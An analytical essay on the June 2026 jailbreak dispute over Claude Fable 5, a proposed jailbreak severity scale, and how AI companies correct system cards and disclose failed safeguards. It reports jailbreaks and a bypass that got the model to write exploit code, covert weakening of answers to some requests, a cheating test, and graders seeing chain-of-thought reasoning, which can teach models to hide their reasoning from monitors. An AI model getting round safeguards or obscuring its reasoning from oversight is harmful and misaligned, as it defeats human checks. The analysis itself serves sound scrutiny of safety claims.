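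3. What does the break give an attacker that other tools do not?

Whether a jailbreak refutes a company's claim is a separate question from how useful it is to criminals. Both questions mattered in June 2026, in a dispute over Claude Fable 5 that led Anthropic to switch the model off for every customer three days after launching it.

### What Anthropic claimed on June 9

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Only selected organisations that defend computer systems got Mythos 5. Everyone could use Fable 5, but if its classifiers flagged a request as touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the request went to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

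In its launch post, Anthropic made several cybersecurity claims of differing strength. It reported that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. It also reported that an unnamed external partner had found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques. Anthropic wrote that its classifiers "prevent Fable from making any progress" on a set of hacking tasks, though according to the caption under the results, nobody had tried to evade the safeguards in those tests. The broadest claim was that the safeguards were "robust enough for a general release".

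The same post contains the main caveats. Testers at the UK government's AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thought it "likely impossible" to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. In a footnote, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or harness (the software around a model) that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards.

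If someone had found a universal jailbreak on June 10, the sentence about the bounty would still have been true, because it reports past results. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without finding one could not have ruled one out. The discovery could only have undermined the verdict that the safeguards were "robust enough". Anthropic put no number on that phrase, but its stated aim implies that the safeguards fail if somebody finds a broad jailbreak with little effort, or uses one widely before Anthropic notices.

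Other people soon described the claim in stronger terms. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on launch day that the safeguards "prevent everyday coders from using the model to hack infrastructure". Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, a short post by a well-known security expert, said that within days people had got past guardrails meant to ensure that the model "can't be used to create cyberattacks". Anthropic had not promised that, but a reader who saw the sentence about "any progress" and missed the caption could reasonably have thought it had.

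### A hacker's claim and Anthropic's denial

Within days of the launch, a hacker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Anthropic told the magazine that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained publicly available general information. The company said it had reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the safeguards.

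If Anthropic's facts are right, the answers Pliny got don't contradict the launch post. He had not shown that he could use the model as if it had no safeguards, and the classifiers don't cover psychological manipulation. The answers also gave an attacker little or nothing new. Outsiders have to take some of this on trust, though, because only Anthropic can check its logs to see which model wrote an answer.

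The denial went too far in one respect. Anthropic said that a true jailbreak must both bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help towards something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) defined jailbreaks simply as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, counted the model's trained refusals among those safeguards, and described a category of "minor" jailbreaks that produce nothing harmful. By those later definitions, Pliny probably did find a minor jailbreak, at least for the answers that came from Fable 5. Anthropic could easily have admitted this, because it had never said that there would be no jailbreaks.

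0DIN, a company that pays for reports of jailbreaks, had a stronger case that Fable 5 was imperfect. It tested its catalogue of known jailbreaks on Fable 5 until Anthropic withdrew the model, and 11 worked. *One jailbreak made headlines, we already had 11* reports that 91 worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7, both older models. More testing time would probably have raised Fable 5's count, so the drop from 91 to 11 somewhat overstates the improvement. It still supports Anthropic's claim that the new safeguards were stronger than the old ones. 0DIN also sells a scanner for this kind of test. It blamed Pliny's post for the government order that followed, but Anthropic and several news organisations trace the order to a report from Amazon.

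### The Amazon report and the order of June 12

That week, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards while testing it. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to *The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction for Fortune (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models.

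Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask a large cloud provider about security risks and that "we don't share the details of these discussions" (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Axios also reported that at least five other companies had called senior officials.

The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic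 refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*).

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

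The government order doesn't by itself show that the jailbreak was serious, because the order had several possible causes. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected it with fears that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic for months over military use of its models.

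Members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department on June 18 for its technical evaluations. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says in its post that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This claim needs confirmation from CAISI. If it is accurate, the government's own testers thought better of the original safeguards than the order suggests.

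### Three readings of the same break

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. Moussouris, who says Anthropic isn't paying her, thought the order was "way out of line" with what the researchers had found. The table compares her view with Anthropic's and with the one Sacks and other officials gave.

| | Anthropic | Moussouris | The administration |
|---|---|---|---|
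| What was the claim? | Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and lesser ones were to be expected | The model should help people defend their software | Guardrails keep Mythos's abilities from people who shouldn't have them |
| Does the break fall within it? | No, because it was narrow | No, because the model was doing its job | Yes, whether the hole is "big or small" |
| What does an attacker gain? | Nothing that weaker models don't offer | Much less than defenders gain | Possible access to abilities beyond those of any other public model |

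Anthropic has the better case on the wording of the claim. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, it could point to what it had said three days earlier about the limits of its safeguards. But the statement already left out one caveat. Anthropic wrote that no testers had yet found a universal jailbreak, and no longer mentioned AISI's progress towards one.

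It is less clear whether the break was a bypass at all. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Moussouris wrote that it was "not a guardrail bypass". But by her own account, Fable 5 had at first refused to do the work. Anthropic later agreed that the researchers had found "a method of bypassing" its safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

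Anthropic described all this as the kind of routine defensive work that its safeguards block only out of caution. That description fits the search for flaws better than it fits the exploit. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a fuller account of its classifiers, in which it listed exploit development among the "high-risk" activities it means to block and said that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that standard, the demonstration included work that Anthropic means to block, even if the code was harmless.

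Anthropic has good evidence that the code was harmless. It tested other models on the same flaws, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, so an attacker would not have needed Fable 5 to get it.

Amazon's researchers tested the technique on software with publicly known flaws and on code in which they had planted flaws themselves. Any competent model might find those. The government feared that the technique would also work on harder targets, where only a Mythos-class model would succeed, and a test on easy targets can't rule that out. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That fairly describes the results in Amazon's report, but a broader claim about the technique would need tests on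 flaws that weaker models miss.

Sacks's argument that the public has Mythos if the guardrails fail holds for a universal jailbreak, but a narrow one exposes only part of what the model can do. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, a standard that no company's model meets. A source made a more reasonable complaint to Axios, that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and should have fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Amazon had found the hole in the guardrails within about two days of the launch. Even if the hole was small, finding it so quickly was a reason to look for bigger ones.

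A better reply from Anthropic on June 12 would have separated the issues: "Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do security work that our classifiers should have blocked. Weaker models can do the same work. We are checking whether the technique also works for more serious requests."

### The fix, the return and the cost

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. His post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

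In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The figure covers only that technique, so it would be wrong to quote it as the share of all jailbreaks that Fable 5 resists.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this, writing that nobody could remove the ability in question without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic acknowledged the increase but gave no number for it. At launch it had said that its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, so it could have updated that figure.

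Even a small false-positive rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Fable 5 gets a million coding requests a day and 100 of them use Amazon's technique. A classifier that catches 99% of those attacks stops 99. If it also mistakenly flags an extra 1% of the harmless requests, it diverts about 10,000 of them, roughly 100 for every attack it stops.

The fix's benefit is also doubtful. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. For the flaws in Amazon's report, the fix therefore barely hinders an attacker. Its security benefit outweighs its drawbacks only if the technique could have done more than the report showed. The fix also helped end the shutdown.

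Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that expert testers were still trying. FAR.AI found none either when it tested Fable 5 with published techniques in July, though its tests don't show what AISI might achieve with more time. As of July, the original claim had not been refuted, and its original caveat still applied.

### A scale for how bad a jailbreak is

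During the dispute nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

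- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero here.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

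The four scores add up to a provisional level. Graders can raise it, for instance if no fix is in sight or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it worse, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, graders stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

Anthropic's examples at the top of the scale include a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack. The one at the bottom is a sample database attack of the kind found in common tutorials, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

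Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j, to show how the date affects the score. If someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and it finds the flaw when no other tool can, capability gain is high. Breadth is zero if the technique finds only this flaw, and higher if it finds others. The last two axes depend on how much skill the technique takes and whether it is public. Graders could then raise the total, because a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons for doing so.

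Suppose the same jailbreak leads a model to the same flaw today. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model did exactly the same thing on both dates. The rating stays at CJS-0 even if the technique is widely available online and works on the first try.

Judging by Anthropic's test results, the flaws and the exploit in Amazon's report would also score zero for capability gain. The jailbreak that made Fable 5 unavailable for nearly three weeks would then be rated informational.

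### Objections to the scale

Anthropic would have a conflict of interest in grading challenges to its own claims, but several things reduce the risk of bias. The criteria are public, so whoever reports a jailbreak can calculate a score and publish it alongside Anthropic's. Graders can't argue a high score down afterwards. Several of the partners compete with Anthropic, and Amazon has already reported a problem in a company it partly owns.

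But the rule against lowering a score applies only to the total. A company that wants a low grade can get it earlier by scoring capability gain as zero. That score takes judgment, because someone has to choose which other tools to compare with and whether to test the technique on anything harder than the original example. Anthropic made both choices in the Amazon case. A government tester such as CAISI or AISI could score capability gain instead, or Anthropic could publish the list of models and flaws it used.

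Another problem is that severity is scored against a moving baseline. As rival models get better at hacking, the same jailbreak of the same model scores lower, even though nobody has fixed anything. Anthropic argues that severity should measure the harm a jailbreak adds, and that an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains nothing from it. That seems right for deciding which jailbreak to fix first.

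CJS scores work badly for comparing one year with another. A company could report no jailbreak above CJS-1 this year, after three at CJS-3 last year, only because its competitors' tools had become more capable. A launch announcement that cites a CJS score should therefore give the date of the comparison and the tools used in it.

The baseline could also become circular. Suppose one technique makes five companies' models produce the same dangerous code, which no model will produce otherwise. If each company counts the other four jailbroken models as available tools, all five can score the jailbreak at zero. Anthropic avoided this in June by pointing out that other models found Amazon's flaws without any bypass. But in the draft, it describes the baseline only as tools and information that attackers already have, which could include jailbroken models.

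0DIN's severity score rises when companies share a weakness, the opposite of Anthropic's scale. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a technique gets up to 2.5 points out of 10 for the share of companies it affects and up to 1.5 for the share of models. A jailbreak that affects all six of six companies scores about two points more on the first measure alone than one that affects a single company. 0DIN's score is therefore better suited to judging how widespread a weakness is across the industry, and Anthropic's to judging what one more jailbreak adds.

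Whether a jailbreak refutes a launch claim depends on what the company claimed, not on either score. If a company announces that nobody can get its model to write an exploit, even a harmless exploit rated CJS-0 disproves the claim. But a company that said only that 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak would still have made an accurate statement if someone found a CJS-4 jailbreak the following week. Customers would then have good reason to ask why the company thought 1,000 hours was enough.

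## Correcting a published figure or description

When a company accepts that one of its claims was wrong, it still has to repair the record. A good correction takes seven steps.

1. Confirm the error. Someone reruns the test or traces the figure back to its source, and works out what kind of mistake it was. A figure copied from the wrong row needs replacing, one that has gone out of date needs a date, and one that people read too broadly needs its conditions back.
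2. Find every place the claim appears, including help pages, sales slides and later system cards that use the figure for comparison.
3. State the old and new versions side by side.
4. Say whether the conclusion changes.
5. Date the change.
6. Keep the old version readable.
7. Tell the people who relied on it.

The invented poison filter blocked 91% of test requests, but the company announced 99%. A full correction would fit in a short paragraph: "Corrected March 12. On March 3 we wrote that our filter blocks 99% of poison requests. The right figure is 91% (1,820 of 2,000 test requests). We copied the result for a different filter. We no longer recommend this one for schools, and we have written to the schools that use it. The original announcement is still available here."

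### Wrong numbers, and numbers that only differ

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, contained wrong numbers for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. The test gives a model coding problems that have no honest solution, to see whether it cheats. On September 2, Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it had fixed the numbers and that it had already published the right ones on August 5, in an addendum about a newer model, Opus 4.1.

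For 28 days, two of the company's public documents gave different results for the same test. Anyone looking up Opus 4 had no reason to open a document about Opus 4.1, so the August figures were little help to them. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the delay, which few readers would have spotted. But the changelog entry omits both the old and new numbers and refers readers to a footnote, even though a July entry records a change as small as a semicolon replaced by a comma.

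Anthropic moved much faster in April 2026. One day after releasing the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a misattributed quotation and corrected the card's account of an outside group's findings. Speed matters here because people probably quote a system card most in its first few days. Showing outside groups the relevant passage before publication would be better still.

Two documents can also give different figures without either being wrong. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives a hallucination rate of 2.4% for the company's o3 model on a set of questions about people, while o3's own card gave 33%. OpenAI explains in the newer card that the earlier tests ran o3 without web browsing, and that because ChatGPT agent can always browse, the fair comparison is with an o3 that can browse too. The older figure is still right for o3 without browsing, so it needs no correction,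 although a note pointing to the later result would help.

OpenAI also chose the comparison that was less favorable to its new product. ChatGPT agent hallucinated on 4.3% of the same questions, which would have looked like a large improvement over 33% but is worse than 2.4%.

Elsewhere in that card, OpenAI left a known mismatch in place. It had made the grading of a multilingual test stricter since testing an earlier product, deep research, and estimated that deep research would now score about 3% lower in each language. It printed the old scores with a note explaining this. The note lets readers adjust for the difference, but anyone who copies the table without it passes on a comparison that favours the older product.

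A good correction entry can be short, as one for the Claude Fable 5 card shows. Until June 25, 2026, the card's executive summary described the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", while the chapter it summarised described it as "very low". Anthropic listed both wordings in the changelog, with the date and the reason for the change. The mistake was there for 16 days in the part of the card that most people read, and it made the model sound riskier than Anthropic believed.

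The one-word correction mattered because Anthropic raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low" in August. A reader who had kept the uncorrected June summary, which already said "low", would have thought that nothing had changed. An outside website still carries that version (Anthropic, 2026).

On the same day in June, the company corrected its description of how it had run a test called BenchCAD. The description included a grading change that the company had not yet made in the runs behind its published scores. The scores did not need to change.

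### Edits that a changelog doesn't reveal

A changelog lists only the changes its author chooses to include. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) compares copies of that card captured on July 8 and July 14. Between those dates, Anthropic altered 251 sentences and added a changelog with an entry about one test, BrowseComp. Nearly all the other changes were to spacing, punctuation and page breaks, and ConductAtlas found no apparent change to the safety findings.

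A changelog doesn't need 250 entries about spacing, but a reader who trusted this one would not have known how much of the text had changed. A reader who compared the files by computer would have had to search 251 differences for one that mattered, and could easily have missed it. ConductAtlas guards against disputes over wording by publishing a fingerprint of each version, a long string of characters computed from the text. Changing even a single comma changes the fingerprint. Companies could publish one with every version at almost no cost.

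The order of entries matters too. In the Fable 5 changelog for June 11, Anthropic listed a spelling change from "behaviour" to "behavior" before the replacement of a safeguard. The safeguard entry is much longer, so readers are unlikely to miss it, but it should have come first.

A company can also disclose a change but describe it too mildly. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objected to how Anthropic described new wording in its safety policy. Under the old wording, a model met the threshold for danger from new biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help people who wanted to build them. Under the new wording, it must be able to stand in for scarce, world-class experts, which is a higher threshold. Anthropic described the change as a revision in the policy itself but as a clarification in the system card.

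Calling the change a clarification mattered within weeks, because readers would expect a clarification to leave the verdict on any model unchanged. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the new threshold, though it found the judgment much less clear than for earlier models. In the same card, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". If thezvi describes the old wording fairly, the model might well have crossed the old threshold.

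### Fable 5's hidden limits

Fable 5 came out on June 9 with four new kinds of restriction. Three were filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a filter passed a request to Opus 4.8, the user saw a notice. The fourth restriction covered work on building the most advanced AI models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train a model across many machines. Fable 5 still answered those requests, but Anthropic had deliberately made the answers worse, and users saw no notice.

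Anthropic had disclosed this in the 319-page system card. It wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", in a passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). The company listed three possible methods: altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it worked, and giving the model a light form of extra training. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

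The effect was negligible for most customers but could be large for the organisations concerned. If the affected 0.03% of traffic all came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average number of requests, Anthropic would have been weakening 30% of the answers they received. AI developers probably send far more requests than the average customer, so the true share was probably lower, though still many times 0.03%.

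Anthropic did not mention the hidden limits in its launch post. It promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn" but covered only the three visible ones. It also wrote that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions with no fallback to Opus 4.8. That was wrong for the people affected by the hidden limits, because those limits never triggered a fallback.

Researchers found the passage within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported reactions from Anthropic's usual critics and from safety experts who normally side with it. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that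 Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic had the right to restrict the model and described the visible filters as consistent, if frustrating. It objected to what it saw as deception, and asked why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier for AI research as well.

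Anthropic explained in a post on X why it had made the safeguard invisible, and *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the post in full. Anthropic said it had wanted to release the model quickly without blocking many innocent requests. It argued that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand people probing it for its limits, and that an invisible one can be narrower.

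This is a sound point about security, and it explains why the company expected more false positives once it made the limits visible. But hiding the limits shifted the burden to users, who might build on a deliberately poor answer when a refusal would have let them know to try another tool. If a researcher had compared Fable 5 with other models on this kind of work, the results would have reflected the sabotage as well as the model's ability.

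On June 10 Anthropic apologised and told reporters that it would make the limits visible. Its post on X is dated June 11 (WinBuzzer, 2026), and it amended the system card the same day. The company said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." From that week, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers whose software calls the model through the API would get a reason for any refusal.

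The change did not satisfy Willison, who would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category altogether. Interconnects added a dated note praising the quick response, but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gave a further reason for the restriction, saying that the safeguards protect the American lead in chips, for example by stopping adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips. That reason does not appear in the original passage or in the section that replaced it. The card refers only to the danger of speeding up AI development, particularly by companies with weaker safeguards.

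Several news reports misstated what had been hidden. AI researchers had been getting a weakened Fable 5, but Quiroz-Gutierrez and Mint both wrote that it had silently switched them to a different, less capable model. Suspected distillation requests had fallen back visibly from the start, but WinBuzzer reported that they would "now" do so. Cybersecurity and biology requests had never been handled secretly either, a distinction Goldman reported correctly.

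Anthropic's critics could object only because the company had published the passage. A competitor that weakened its model in the same way without disclosing it would have faced less criticism. That is a reason to judge the hidden limits more harshly than the disclosure, since otherwise companies will learn to disclose less.

### What the amended card preserved

The original description of the limits was accurate when Anthropic published it. The company then changed the product, so the card needed an update. Anthropic rewrote the passage, but a good update would have kept the old description beside the new one, with the dates each applied. The card's cover is still dated June 9, but the section on new safeguards describes a classifier that Anthropic introduced later.

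Anthropic recorded in the changelog that it had described "the initial version" of these safeguards and had since updated their behaviour, and it listed the sections it had altered. It did not mention in the entry that the initial version was invisible, but it linked to the post on X, which explains this.

Anthropic removed the three methods, both percentages and the sentence about invisibility from the section. It gave no new estimate of how many requests the replacement would catch, although it had warned that the number of false positives might rise. It also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models running the first version, calling it "no longer relevant", though the footnote was still relevant to anyone who had used the model in those first days.

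Anthropic kept some of the history in the amended card's section on the model's welfare. It explains there that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and that early prototypes, unlike the version it launched, caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The amended card therefore covers the hidden limits' effects on Claude more fully than their effects on customers.

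Older versions are hard to find. The June 11 edition has its own address on Anthropic's server, but the changelog doesn't link to it. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an outside page that keeps its own copy, says the official link leads to the current file. The disputed wording is easiest to find on the blogs that attacked it. Willison left his quotation in place and added an update below it, and Anthropic should have done roughly the same.

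The date of an edit can also mislead readers. The amended card describes an option that lets developers automatically reroute flagged requests on Anthropic's servers. In its June 11 post, Anthropic wrote that this option would start giving reasons for refusals only "in the next few days". The company had therefore amended the card before it finished changing the system, and on June 12 it switched Fable 5 off for everyone. A changelog should give both the date the document changed and the date the system changed.

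In the statements that Willison and the Fortune reporters quote, Anthropic also did not offer to notify the affected organisations. It could probably have identified many of them, because it had announced that it would keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days for safety purposes. A better entry would have read: "From June 9 we deliberately weakened Fable 5's answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, without telling users. We are replacing this with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. We are contacting the organisations affected, who may want to repeat their work."

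### Whether corrections reach people

Even a complete correction leaves some people believing the old claim. The best-known measurements come from advertising. Warner-Lambert had promoted its mouthwash Listerine for decades as a help against colds. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to state in its next $10 million of advertising that Listerine would not prevent colds or sore throats or make them milder. A court upheld the order in 1977 but struck out the statement's opening words, "Contrary to prior advertising".

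Warner-Lambert ran the statement for 16 months, as five seconds in the middle of a 30-second television commercial. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) reviews surveys taken during the campaign, which found that belief in the cold claim fell significantly. Even so, 42% of Listerine users thought the company was still promoting it as a cold remedy, and 57% said its supposed medical effects were a key reason for buying it, compared with 15% among users of a rival brand.

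Part of that last gap exists because people who believe in a remedy are more likely to buy it. The correction was also weak. It came in the middle of a commercial urging viewers to buy Listerine, and although it said that Listerine doesn't prevent colds, the court had removed the words that would have told viewers the company was retracting an earlier claim.

Scientists, like consumers, often miss corrections. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined 13,252 passages in the biomedical literature that cited a paper after its retraction, and found that only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Some of the citing authors had probably finished writing before the notice appeared. Others may have been working from a copy saved years earlier, which would not show the notice. Downloaded system cards likewise don't show later corrections.

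People who do see a correction may still reason from the original claim. In a 1994 experiment, Johnson and Seifert gave participants a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Participants first read that a closet had held oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. When asked about details such as the thick smoke, many still blamed the paint and gas, even though they remembered the correction. They did so less when the researchers supplied another cause, such as evidence of arson.

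Misinformation still has some influence after it is corrected, though usually a small one. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 results covering 6,527 people and found an average effect of r = −0.05, where zero would mean that the correction had removed the influence completely. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, and worse when people had heard the claim repeatedly or the correction came late.

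This is a reason for a company to correct its own claims quickly and to give readers a replacement for whatever it withdraws. The correction "Fixed incorrect evaluation numbers" withdraws a result without supplying another.

Researchers in such experiments also show participants the correction directly, whereas most people who read a launch announcement will never open a changelog. The correction therefore has to go on the announcement as well. On June 9, Anthropic added a dated note to the Fable 5 launch post crediting the company that had developed some of the material for a biology test, but in November the post still had no note about the hidden limits.

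## Disclosing that a safeguard or test did not work as stated

A company can describe a safeguard sincerely and still be wrong because the safeguard doesn't work the way its makers think. For example, someone may have turned a filter off for one group of users, or left a supposedly sealed test environment connected to the internet. A company can fix a wrong word or number by correcting the text, but if a safeguard has failed, it also has to find out whether anyone was harmed in the meantime.

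In a full disclosure, the company states what it had promised, what happened instead, when the failure began, and how it found out. It also states whom the failure affected, what harm the company looked for and how, which earlier claims need changing, and what it has fixed.

A disclosure is more useful if it explains how the company found the fault, even when that is embarrassing. A routine check that caught the fault within a week will probably catch the next one, but if someone found it by accident after a year, there are probably others. It also helps to explain how the company looked for harm, since a company that kept no logs can truthfully report that it found no evidence of misuse.

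### Eleven months without the filters

In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with extra protections against helping anyone make a biological weapon. It wrote that it used "real-time classifier guards trained to block uses of concern", and that it gave some users models whose output the classifiers did not restrict.

From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where paid contractors converse with models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed this in its Risk Report of August 14. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone seeking to make a weapon.

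The May 2025 promise was not strictly false, because of the exemption for "some users", but most readers would have pictured a small group of trusted researchers. Anthropic had not noticed the gap. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging on these platforms.

Without logs, Anthropic had to search the raw conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 checked everything the contractors had typed and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served a harmless or a harmful purpose.

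Anthropic published enough numbers to show where this search was weak. It acknowledged in a footnote that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's conversations would have been among the 378, where dangerous questions were normal, and staff read only 30 of those. Even if all 30 were harmless, up to 34 of the 378 could have been harmful, at the usual 95% confidence level. Anthropic had just searched 133 million exchanges, so reading the other 348 would not have added much work. The result also depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses a dangerous conversation.

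In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low". It now rates the February risk as "low", explaining that it had not considered the feedback platforms at all. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a "quiet" downgrade. Anthropic stated the change openly, but in a 186-page report that also raised the risk rating for misaligned models, and most press coverage led with that increase.

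The company judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of the same kind existed. It already knew of one other case, in which a few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which was open to them for about two weeks without the biological classifiers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

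### Graders that could read the model's reasoning

In spring 2026, OpenAI disclosed a fault in its training. Many models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer, and companies monitor it for signs of bad intentions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader, usually another model, scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader is given the reasoning, the model may learn to leave out anything that would lower its score. Its reasoning would then look innocent whatever the model was doing. OpenAI's practice was therefore to withhold the reasoning from graders.

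Graders had seen it in some of the training for OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI discovered this after it built a system to detect the mistake automatically and ran that system on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

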